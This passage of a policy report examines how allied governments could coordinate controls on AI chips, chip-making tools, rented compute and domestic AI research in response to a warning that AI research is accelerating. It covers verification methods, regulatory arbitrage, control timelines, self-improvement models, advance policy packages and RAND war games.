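Allies would have to agree on which governments could halt chips in other countries. The Dutch government objects to the United States deciding which machines ASML may sell, so it would probably not let the United States halt chips in Dutch data centres. Each government could instead agree to stop workloads on its own territory when an ally asked, but this would be slower and would depend on the host government's willingness to comply.

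### Capping training runs and gathering the chips

The strictest of the four proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit organisation that believes superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. An American and Chinese coalition would sort training runs by size:

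- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody could carry out the run.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the coalition would have to approve and monitor it.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers would need no permission.

Some existing models exceed the upper limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using such models, but no developer could train another on that scale.

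The agreement would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. An H100 performs up to about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a hidden cluster of that size could not complete a banned run in any useful time, but it could reach 10²² FLOP in a week. About 750 H100s, the threshold in the American rule on foreign data centres, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days, so allies who wanted a cap this strict would need a much lower reporting threshold than the American one.

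Any fixed limit on computing weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, so after two years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what takes nine times as much today. They would therefore also ban research that makes AI more capable in general, and enforce the ban through whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and interviews with researchers. They expect that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" and accept them only because they think superintelligence is uniquely dangerous.

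The draft is strict, but it is less suited to an acceleration warning than it might seem, because Scher and colleagues designed it to take effect before AI could automate much of AI research. They write that if AI could already do this, governments would have to control how people ran AI systems as well as which ones they trained, which would require more invasive measures.

### Making chip imports conditional on domestic rules

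Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would use the supply of chips to persuade countries to regulate their own developers. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects civilian nuclear plants, would certify each country's rules for advanced AI. Countries without certified rules could not import state-of-the-art chips.

Belfield would build the system in phases. Each advanced chip would first get a unique identity in a registry. Sellers would then record every transfer, and auditors would check chips at random. Later, manufacturers would add security features to the chips, and finally the agency would use the registry to support its inspections. He thinks chips suit this approach better than nuclear materials do, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use item that nuclear suppliers control has six to 59 manufacturers.

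The agreement would work best on countries that must import chips and have few already. It resembles the AI Diffusion Framework, which offered more chips to governments that aligned their export controls, but it would also require rules on AI development. It would put little pressure on the United States, which designs most of the chips and hosts most of the computing. Belfield says that building the institutions may take years or decades, so the agreement could not be an early response to a warning.

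### How allies could check one another

A government that slowed its own companies would want to know that its partners were doing the same. It would need to check that known data centres followed the rules and that nobody was running a large hidden one. Each method below can do only part of this.

| Method | What it could establish | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | Misses chips sold or smuggled earlier | Possible now for new chips, harder for old ones |
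| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | Does not reveal what the chip is doing | Possible now or soon |
| Power monitoring | Whether a large undeclared site may exist | Cannot find small clusters | Possible now for large sites |
| Inspection | What is in a building and whether anyone has tampered with it | Needs consent and staff, and may expose secrets | Possible now |
| Remote attestation, a chip's signed report of what it is running | Whether the work follows the rules | Owners may refuse the necessary software | Early stages |

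A registry of advanced chips is mostly an administrative task, since a few companies make nearly all of them. Finding the chips that already exist is harder. Scher and colleagues say governments must find these older chips even if new ones soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many chips escape monitoring.

Governments can check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signed message. Light in optical fibre covers about 2,000 kilometres in ten milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This could distinguish a chip in Texas from one in Singapore, but not one in the Netherlands from one in Germany. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisers, lists chip location and the amount and allocation of computing among the things governments can verify today or in the near future.

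Power monitoring works for large clusters because AI chips use so much electricity. At roughly 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, which a grid operator would notice. MIRI's draft allows 16 H100s, which draw about 11 kilowatts, no more than a powerful electric shower. Scher and colleagues would combine electricity data with supply records, intelligence and surprise inspections.

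Knowing what the chips are doing is the hardest part. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access to them at first. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, governments could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a shared facility, inspected by all parties, where they could check confidential information without revealing it.

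Allies could begin with less than this. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, information security and company governance. Allies might accept such audits from one another even if they would not accept them from China. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that any verification system can work without trust. Governments would still have to believe the initial declarations of computing power and trust that inspectors were not collecting intelligence. Allies would also worry about commercial secrets, since an American auditor in a French data centre might see work that competes with that of American companies.

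### When a developer moves its research abroad

If one country caps computing, developers have a reason to move the restricted work to another. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* gives this regulatory arbitrage as one reason for common rules, and finds strong benefits in international rules for compute providers.

Suppose Country A adopts the 70% and 25% minimum shares, while its ally Country B has no limits. A developer has 400,000 AI chips in A and 100,000 in B. If the rule covered all 500,000, the developer would have at most 25,000 left for unpublished research and training. But A counts only the chips on its territory, which leaves 20,000 for that work. The developer serves all its customers from A, copies its code and models to B, and uses all 100,000 chips in B for research. It has 120,000 chips for unpublished work, nearly five times as many as A intended, without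 breaking any law.

A's chip export controls would come too late, because the chips are already in B. The American rule on data centres abroad would not help either, since it does not restrict allied companies. A could require a licence to send model weights abroad, but the developer might have moved them before the cap took effect.

A could instead apply the cap to everything its companies do worldwide. This would close much of the gap, but A's auditors would still need B's permission to enter data centres there, and the rule would not cover a company based in B. For the cap to hold, B would need to match A on several points:

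- **What counts as research.** If B limited only training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer could move its smaller experiments there.
- **How to count chips.** If the limit were a number of chips, the countries would need a shared total, or a developer could use its full allowance in each of them. Percentage limits avoid this problem, but they let research grow whenever the developer buys more chips.
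- **When the limit starts.** If B started three months after A, the developer could use those months for a large training run.
- **Who can check and stop the work.** B would need a legal right to see records, admit auditors and suspend a job.

B's penalties and paperwork could differ as long as companies took them seriously.

If the United States capped AI computing, American developers could at first move only part of their research to allied countries, which have a small share of the world's AI computing power, much of it already in use by customers. A British cap would be much easier to escape, because a developer could rent chips in the United States. Smaller allies would therefore need the United States to adopt matching rules more than it would need theirs.

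### Objections and replies

#### Abuse by governments

Officials who could see and stop every large workload might use that power to favour one company, as Chan and colleagues fear, or to punish one that criticises them. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse chip tracking and the monitoring of researchers. But they reply that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people at a private company would control superintelligent AI, a greater concentration of power. That answer will persuade only people who think superintelligence is coming soon.

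Astral Codex Ten defends Plan A's registrations and inspections by comparing them to the long-standing regulation of foods such as eggs and milk. The comparison is fair for factory registration, but it doesn't cover the power to shut down every site remotely, which no food regulator has.

The danger also depends on the rule, because a fixed percentage for every company leaves officials less discretion than a judgement about risk, as Lifland and colleagues acknowledge. Allies could reduce the danger somewhat by letting foreign auditors check whether a government was exempting one of its own companies.

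#### Lost benefits

Slower AI progress could delay medical discoveries and other gains. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, would limit this delay by restricting only the kinds of automated research that posed severe risks, and only after they crossed a set threshold. Companies would then have an incentive to move computing to customers, new applications or safety research. Lifland and colleagues' 70% minimum would similarly give people more use of existing models, provided enough customers wanted them. MIRI's agreement would delay gains far more because it could hold back general-purpose AI for decades, though it would allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

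Even so, Fist, Khan and colleagues, who also work at IFP, write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They prefer preparations that would be cheap or useful even if automated research never became dangerous, such as better verification technology.

#### Rivals that do not join

If allies slowed down and China did not, China could catch up. Amodei says democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

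ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more optimistic about caps. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They train on the answers of American models, reuse methods that American laboratories have already tested, and sometimes obtain secrets, so they would have less to follow if American progress slowed. Each improvement also takes several times more computing than the last, so a company that gave up a large share of its chips would lose less ground than one might expect. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

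The American advantage in chips supports this view. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at roughly 16 to one, although Epoch AI's figures on chip locations imply about seven to one. The view's weak point is the estimate of how much Chinese developers rely on American work, which nobody can test without an actual slowdown. If they could keep up their pace without that work, a lead of six or seven months would not last long under a strict cap.

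Governments may also find that no lead seems large enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that people in Washington told her the United States should get further ahead before slowing down, but none could say how far. An agreement with China would ease this worry for a time, but Scher and colleagues expect that without worldwide enforcement, developers elsewhere would catch up within a couple of years.

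## Would joint controls take effect soon enough to matter?

Some controls could take effect early enough to change the course of an AI acceleration, but the ones allies have used most, on chips and chip-making tools, work slowly. In past cases, the time between trigger and legal effect ranged from a few hours to 329 days. Even after a control on new chips or tools takes effect, a rival keeps the ones it already owns. How much the delay matters depends on how fast AI research would speed up and whether it would need new hardware, and researchers are unsure about both.

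### How long each case took

The table counts days from the event that started each clock.

| Case | Start of the clock | Days to announcement | Days to legal effect | Preparation beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American controls on Russia | Invasion, 24 February 2022 | 0 | 0 | About five months of US–EU work on export controls |
| EU controls on Russia | Same | 1 | 1 (adoption) | Same |
| Japanese ban on chips and other goods for Russia | Same | 1 | 22 | Remote talks with Washington before the invasion |
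| Japanese controls on chip-making tools | American rules, 7 October 2022 | 175 | 289 | American pressure from well before October 2022 |
| Dutch controls on chip-making tools | Same | 152 | 329 | Same, after talks about EUV machines from 2018 |
| MATCH Act | The day the bill becomes law | Not applicable | 150 to 300, depending on the version | In Congress since April 2026 |
| American order on two Anthropic models | Letter of 12 June 2026 | 0 | 0 | None made public |
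| American rule on data centres abroad | Release, 16 November 2026 | 0 | 3, or 93 for existing operators | A known gap since at least October 2023 |

The two tool rows include the 112 days between the American tool rules and the private understanding with Japan and the Netherlands. The Russia controls look much faster partly because the bargaining came before the invasion. Counting from the start of the US–EU working group in September 2021, the American controls on Russia took at most about five months, close to the shortest MATCH Act deadline.

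The MATCH Act's final deadline is not yet public, though Hindustan Times reports that allies would get eight months. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the deadline could fall anywhere from 30 May to 27 October 2027.

Allies would have less time than that to write their rules. The U.S. House committee text requires American officials to start asking allies for controls immediately, but gives the officials 90 days to decide which tools and factories to list. If the officials used all 90, allies would have 150 days left to match the list.

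The June order was the fastest case, but it was also the simplest. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, reports that Anthropic received the letter at 5.21 pm Washington time and announced the shutdown the same day. One government gave an order to one company under its own law, and it did not need its allies' agreement or give them a chance to object.

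### How far AI could advance in the meantime

If some measure of AI ability doubled every four months, it would grow by about 13% in the 22 days that Japan needed for its Russia ban. It would reach about 2.3 times its starting level in 150 days, and about 6.5 times in the 329 days of the Dutch case (four months is about 122 days, and 2^(329/122) is roughly 6.5).

These figures are only an illustration. The four-month doubling time is a round number between two trends that Chan and colleagues use. The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by METR, has doubled about every three months since 2024. Training efficiency, meaning the ability a developer gets from a given amount of computing, doubles about every four and a half months through better software. Growth over 329 days would be twelvefold with a three-month doubling time and threefold with a seven-month one, which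 was METR's earlier trend.

Neither trend measures danger. A system that can handle tasks 6.5 times as long is not 6.5 times as dangerous, and much of the growth would happen with or without export controls. Training runs give a more concrete sense of the delay. They can take three months or more for the largest models, so a developer could complete three in a row in 329 days.

#### What the returns to research effort imply

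A steady doubling time also leaves out the very thing that an acceleration warning is about, which is that doublings might come faster and faster. Chan and colleagues model this with the returns to research effort, *r*. In their model, the quality of AI software, *A*, improves at a rate that depends on the amount of research labour, *E*:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and β describes how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better. If AI systems do all the research, *E* grows in step with *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises over time only if λ is larger than β, which means *r* = λ/β is above 1.

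Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% ranges of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Chan and colleagues average the central estimates of the two exponents, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality raises the pace of progress by about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of current progress takes about five weeks.

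The 17 months begin when AI systems take over all AI research, which has not happened, and the calculation assumes that no shortage of compute or data slows progress. The formula also gives an infinite pace after about 19 months, which Chan and colleagues point out is impossible because of real limits, such as problems that researchers must solve in sequence.

Controls that took as long as the Dutch ones would start 329 days after full automation. By the same arithmetic, software quality would have doubled about three times by then, and progress would be a little over twice as fast as today. The tenfold pace would come about six months later, so the controls would have only that long to work before the most extreme part of the speed-up.

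Allies would have more time if the warning came before full automation. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI systems automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. If allies had started a Dutch-speed process on 30 November 2026, the day of the British warning, their controls would take effect in late October 2027, about eight months before then. Full automation could come later, since such projects are only part of AI research. It could also come sooner than expected, and METR's trend is a weak basis for planning to the month.

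### What a late cut-off leaves behind

Controls on chips and chipmaking tools limit how much computing power a rival can add, but they do not remove what it already has. If a rival held 100 units of computing power and was adding 5 a month, controls that stopped all additions would still leave it with 100.

| When the cut-off takes effect | Rival's computing power after 11 months |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 100 |
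| After 11 months, with purchases at the usual rate | 155 |
| After 11 months, with purchases at double the rate | 210 |

The Dutch controls took about eleven months. In this example, that delay gives the rival 55 extra units, and stockpiling gives it another 55. An expected cut-off may therefore leave the rival with more than twice as much computing power as an immediate one would.

Chinese purchases of chip-making tools suggest this is a realistic worry. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts Chinese purchases of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026 at more than $13 billion. Some of those machines went to factories for ordinary chips, so not all the purchases were stockpiling. But a stockpiled tool is more useful than a stockpiled chip, because it keeps making chips for years.

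Whether 210 units is alarming depends on what the allies fear. Suppose the allies start with 1,000 units and the rival with 100, and the allies' stock doubles every seven months, the rate that Epoch AI estimates for the world's AI chips. After 11 months the allies would have about 2,970 units. The rival would have 3.4% as much after an immediate cut-off and 7.1% after a late one with stockpiling, so it would have fallen further behind either way. That would somewhat reassure a government worried about losing its lead, but it would be much less reassuring to one that fears any developer could lose control of its systems, because 210 units can run about twice as many AI systems as 100 regardless of what the allies own.

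Better software also lets old chips do more training. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a rival stuck at 100 units could, 11 months from now, do as much training as 540 units could do today, provided it kept up with the best methods. At that rate, the difference between 100 and 210 units equals about five months of software progress. An early cut-off would give the allies more time, though perhaps not much.

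### Which controls would work first

#### Access to models and rented chips

Cutting off access to AI models would be fastest, since Anthropic did it within hours in June. Cutting off rented chips would take longer if allies copied the 90 days the American rule gives existing operators, though a shorter period is technically possible. The rule might soon have firmer legal support. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act, one of the chip bills in the defence package, includes provisions against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centres abroad.

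This is also the only denial measure that quickly takes away computing power a rival is already using. However, it reaches only chips outside the rival's territory and models whose weights are not public.

#### Limits on data centres at home

Limits on allies' own data centres could work almost as quickly, because they too apply to machines that are already running. The delay would come from getting the legal authority to impose them. None of the cases in the table involved a government ordering its own companies to stop AI research, so there is no record of how long such an order would take. A country whose officials already had the power to issue one might need days, while a country that had to pass a law could need many months.

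#### AI chips

Controls on AI chips can become law quickly, as the American ones did in October 2022, two weeks after their announcement. But their effect builds up slowly. With an immediate cut-off, the rival in the example would have 23% less computing power after six months than it would otherwise have had, and 38% less after a year.

The effect on China would probably be smaller still, because American rules already block the best chips. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Eastland. Much of what allies could still cut off is therefore smuggled chips and foreign-made parts, especially the memory that Huawei's AI chips need.

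#### Chip-making tools

Controls on tools would take effect last. IO+ reports an estimate that even a halt to ASML's maintenance would take 12 to 18 months to reduce Chinese output, and the legal delay would add to that. If allies stopped servicing at the end of a 150-day deadline, the first losses would appear about 17 months after the MATCH Act became law. In Chan and colleagues' model, going from full automation to a tenfold pace also takes about 17 months.

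The losses might also be smaller if Washington licensed some of the servicing. China adopted decrees this year that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so China could punish a toolmaker that stopped its repairs to obey another country's rules. Tool controls are still the main way to limit how many AI chips China makes in the 2030s, but they are a poor response to an acceleration that allies expect within a year or two.

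### Does a software-driven acceleration need new chips?

The main objection to controlling only chips and chipmaking tools is that a software-driven acceleration would not need more of them, so restricting new hardware would not affect the process the allies were worried about.

The answer depends on whether extra thinking can make up for scarce experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research compute and research labour. If σ is above 1, researchers can manage with less compute, for example by designing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, adding researchers soon stops helping because they have to wait for experiments, and Whitfill and Wu consider an intelligence explosion implausible.

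The estimate of σ, which measures how easily computing can replace researchers, comes from companies' past choices. Researchers' pay has risen relative to the price of computing, so if computing is a good substitute for researchers, companies should have shifted strongly towards it. The data consist of only 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

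The result depended on how they defined compute. When they counted all research compute, σ was 2.58, so compute would not be much of an obstacle. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, σ was −0.10, not statistically different from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding large experiments would produce no extra progress. The two estimates differ because computing became cheaper while the largest models grew so fast that an experiment at their scale became more expensive.

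Neither figure is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company and in every year. In effect, they assumed that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The one-third ratio may be wrong even for recent years, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had been stable for a decade, but there is no good evidence that it was.

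More recent work has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI systems take over research tasks but leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so it cannot show whether a compute shortage would stop an intelligence explosion.

#### Signs that a frozen stock of chips would slow software

Other evidence gives some reason to think a cut-off would slow a rival's software as well as its hardware. Chan and colleagues expect *r* to be lower for a developer whose compute has stopped growing, partly because some software improvements depend on bigger machines. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high levels of training compute but relatively small ones at low levels.

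Similarly, Gundlach and colleagues found that training methods improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale and 1.5 a year at small scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which better methods stop helping once they outgrow the available computing power. A rival with a fixed number of chips would then eventually stop improving. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have favoured methods that work at large scale because compute was growing. A rival that could not get more chips would have a strong reason to look for methods that don't need more.

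#### Why the existing stock still matters

Even if compute does not hold up experiments, AI researchers still need chips to run on. In Chan and colleagues' formula, a developer with half as many chips runs half as many AI researchers. With their average λ of 1.40, that developer would take about 2.6 times as long to reach any given level of software, so the 17 months would become almost four years. With a λ of 1, it would take twice as long. These figures ignore anything the slower developer could copy from the leader, which may be a lot for Chinese developers.

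The objection is therefore right about new chips in the first year or so. During that time, the more useful measures are those that affect machines already in use, which are cloud restrictions on a rival and data-centre limits on the allies themselves. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is closer to the truth, controls on new chips would also be useful, even if they took effect several months late, because a rival could not make up for the missing chips by adding AI researchers.

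### Evidence that the loop is still too weak

The case for acting within days also assumes that AI research has begun, or will soon begin, to speed itself up. Cunningham and colleagues, economists and METR researchers including Whitfill and Wu, tested this with a measure they call self-sustaining acceleration. It means that AI progress speeds up even if the number of researchers and amount of compute stay the same.

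One way to test whether AI acceleration would sustain itself is to multiply three quantities: how much software improves with more research effort, how much research effort rises with AI capability, and how much capability rises with better software. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. One estimate puts the first quantity at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, measuring capability on Epoch AI's index. The second would then have to be at least about 0.15, meaning that each additional point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

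The best estimate so far is that each additional point goes with a productivity gain of about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear productivity gain from AI. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, which is roughly 9% a point, compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overstated the gain, in which case the true figure is lower.

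Other evidence makes an imminent explosion seem less likely. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and skilled forecasters 8%, that the growth rate of computing power available to AI, adjusted for better software, would triple by 2029. Local opposition has slowed data-centre construction in the United States, where developers cancelled at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026.

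But the 9% is an average over about a year and a half, and the gain per point seems to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to keep rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues also leaves out a slower loop, in which better AI earns more revenue and the revenue pays for more chips. Chip controls would weaken that loop in a rival country, even if the software loop did not need new hardware.

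If the 9% is roughly right, allies still have time for measures that take most of a year, but they might not notice when that time runs out. The threshold is a few percentage points of productivity per point on an index, and the companies that could measure it have not published the data. A government might therefore not learn that AI research had crossed the threshold until some months later.

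## What could allies agree in advance so that measures are ready?

Allies could agree on a package that each government keeps ready to sign. It would contain draft national rules, a description of the evidence that would trigger them, a named decision-maker in each country, exemptions for one another's companies, aid for states that lose sales, an expiry date and a way to undo the measures after a false alarm. Allies used versions of most of these in their controls on Russia or on chips. They have no experience of using AI progress as a trigger or of sharing the cost of lost sales, and no government appears to have published a complete package.

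### Who has called for preparation

The most detailed plan is American. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes 23 recommendations, mostly to the US government. Some would help officials judge a warning, such as the recommendation to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests advanced models, a budget of at least $84 million a year. Seven aim to extend the American lead in AI, for example through stronger controls on American and allied chip-making tools.

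The Institute for Progress, which published the report, supports the MATCH Act and estimates that existing controls on chipmaking tools let the United States and its suppliers produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China can. But American developers can use only about ten times as much computing power as Chinese developers, because China also gets chips through licensed sales, smuggling, orders placed by companies in third countries, and rental abroad. The White House has asserted that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips rented in Thailand.

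The institute thinks closing these gaps, stopping Chinese companies from copying American models' answers, and preventing theft of model weights could extend the American lead from about eight months to over two years. This best case depends partly on an industry estimate. None of the 23 recommendations is to compensate allied companies for lost sales.

Allen and Goldston address the allies directly. They recommend that allies:

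- stop their citizens from supporting advanced chip production in China;
- restrict AI chips and related technology for China as a whole;
- create equivalents of the foreign direct product rule;
- punish violations heavily enough to deter them;
- spend more on licensing and enforcement.

Allies would need to start on most of this before a warning, because passing new laws and training inspectors takes time. Penalties also matter, because a company might pay a small fine rather than lose a customer. In 2024 the United States fined the chipmaker GlobalFoundries $500,000 for shipping wafers to a restricted Chinese company, which was only about 3% of what the shipments were worth.

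Others want a permanent forum. *COCOM's daughter?*, by Wolf and Weinstein, argues that allies went beyond the old limits on what they would control together when they imposed controls on Russia, and that a new multilateral regime should build on those controls. *Kevin Wolf Testimony* adds that allies will adopt new kinds of control only if they believe their own security requires it.

#### Calls for middle powers to act together

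Under some proposals, countries would act without waiting for the United States. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an essay by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. They want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the EU's members to make access to their combined markets depend on safety tests and independent audits. These countries would share a system for reporting incidents, and could agree a common agenda before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, also calls for joint monitoring of incidents with crisis protocols, and warns against improvising them.

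Market access gives countries without chips influence, but it is poorly suited to an acceleration warning because a laboratory can use a model to automate its own research without selling it in Seoul or Brussels. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead through its G20 presidency but needs the support of the United States and China. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that campaigners should appeal to middle powers' national interests instead of to global governance. For a control package, that probably means showing the Dutch or Japanese government what it would gain.

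Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. If so, preparation matters more, because the period in which governments could agree would be too short to start drafting.

### What each part has to settle

#### Draft rules

Each draft would have to name the goods, services or data-centre work it covers and the law that permits the control. The United States had a rule largely ready before Russia invaded Ukraine, and the Dutch added machines to an existing list overnight in 2024. Governments could also exchange drafts to find mismatched definitions before the controls are needed.

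Allies would have fewer precedents to follow when drafting rules on remote access and limits on domestic AI research. In many countries, officials may lack the power to impose such limits, so the government would have to draft a bill and parliament would have to pass it before any warning. The bill could give a minister a temporary power that parliament can cancel.

#### The evidence that would trigger them

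The Institute for Progress, which would restrict automated research only after a developer crossed a set threshold, illustrates what the thresholds might be:

- models improving by more than a set amount over a given period;
- an AI system finding an efficient way to break widely used encryption;
- an AI system designing and making an effective biological weapon with cheap, commercially available equipment;
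- AI systems causing more than a set amount of harm through behaviour that their developers did not intend.

The institute stresses that these are not proposals. Only the first measures acceleration, but it is the hardest to define because the result depends on which tests officials choose. The encryption threshold would be easier to confirm, but an AI system might reach it long after research had sped up, or without any speed-up.

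Evidence would also have to reach the people who judge it. IAPS's *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a clearinghouse in the US government that would collect reports of dangerous AI abilities from developers and other researchers, then pass them to the agencies that could respond. Allies could link similar offices in each country and have them collect measures of research speed as well. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which connects national AI institutes, would be a good place to agree on how to measure acceleration.

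Such a trigger has no close precedent, because the Russia controls responded to an invasion and the MATCH Act relies on deadlines. Campaigners have also found it difficult to define AI thresholds. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reports that more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Their statement left governments to negotiate what the lines should be.

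#### Who decides

Each country could name the minister who would sign its rules, a deputy, and anyone the minister must consult. Allies acted under their own national laws in 2022 and 2023. Separate national decisions are slower than a joint vote, but the Dutch objections to the MATCH Act suggest that few allies would accept a vote that bound them. EU members would also need to choose between national lists, which one minister can change quickly, and sanctions, which any member state can block.

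A joint panel could judge the evidence. Governments would have to decide whether its finding was binding or only advisory, and whether a country could act before the panel had finished.

#### Mutual exemptions

The United States has already exempted partners in its Russia and quantum controls, and it exempted Japan based on a promise. Under a package, it could exempt any ally that had shared an acceptable draft and promised to sign it by a certain date. The exemption would end if the ally missed that date.

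Allies have not tried this for rented computing, where an exemption would be worth little without common customer checks.

#### Aid for states that lose sales

The closest precedent for allies paying for one another's lost sales to a rival is a government compensating its own people. When President Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980, the American government took over exporters' contracts and bought grain to support farmers. The EU helped the members that depended most on Russian oil by giving them exceptions to its ban.

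A fund to compensate companies could compare each company's sales to the restricted customers with its average over the previous three years, then cover a fixed share of the lost profit until the controls expired. Averaging over three years would limit the gain to a company that had sold unusually large amounts just before the warning. Allies would also have to decide how much each country pays, and there is a good case for the United States paying most, since its developers would gain most from slowing a Chinese competitor. The package would also need shared mineral stocks in case China retaliated.

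#### Expiry and reversal

The EU's economic sanctions on Russia are a well-tested precedent for expiry dates. They lapse every six months unless all member states renew them, so a single government can threaten to block renewal. Allies could avoid this by having each country renew its own rules, though a rival could then concentrate its pressure on the least committed government.

How long a control should last depends on how quickly it takes effect. Ninety days might suit limits on rented chips or domestic research, which take effect quickly. Controls on chip-making tools take much longer to reduce output, so 90 days would do little except stop further purchases while officials checked the warning.

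Allies also need a procedure for lifting measures early, because an expiry date alone could leave a mistaken control in force for months. An agreed package could specify which new evidence would end the measures, who would examine it, and how quickly old licences would become valid again. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models had no published test for when to lift them.

In November 1979, American air-defence aircraft took off on a false warning after someone mistakenly transmitted a recorded attack scenario. According to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, built-in checks exposed the error in under six minutes, and the aircraft returned. Officials checking an acceleration warning would need far longer, because they might have to repeat tests or inspect company records. They also couldn't undo everything, since China might keep its retaliation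 in place after the allies had lifted their controls.

### What war games have tested

RAND, an American research organisation, has run many games about AI crises. In one scenario from its *Infinite Potential* series, China exploits Americans' anger over lost jobs and unsafe AI, spreads propaganda, and then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND ran this scenario seven times between June 2025 and April 2026, in two-hour sessions, with players including former federal officials acting as government policymakers.

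Players in the exercise struggled to identify who was responsible quickly enough to respond. They considered cooperation with allies essential but found that mechanisms for it were still lacking. RAND recommends joint attribution, export controls and dedicated institutions for allied responses. The exercise is useful evidence of how hard it is for allies to agree on facts under pressure, but its scenario involved hostile acts, whereas an acceleration warning may involve no attack.

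The series includes several other sets:

- RAND held 17 games in Europe or with European scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026, asking players for immediate and longer-term responses (RAND).
- It drew on 26 games for its work on loss of control, with scenarios that included a surprise cyber crisis and the politics of energy on the Korean peninsula (RAND).
- Another 26 games, some of which may overlap with the previous set, covered economic disruption and usually had 10 to 16 players. From these, RAND recommends emergency spending powers that legislators approve in advance and that start when job losses cross a threshold.

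RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a separate game about how national leaders might behave towards other states as they adopt human-level AI. RAND's summaries of these games do not describe allies negotiating a package of chip or computing controls against a deadline. A two-hour game could not test much of that process, which includes slow steps such as legal drafting, cabinet approval and customs instructions.

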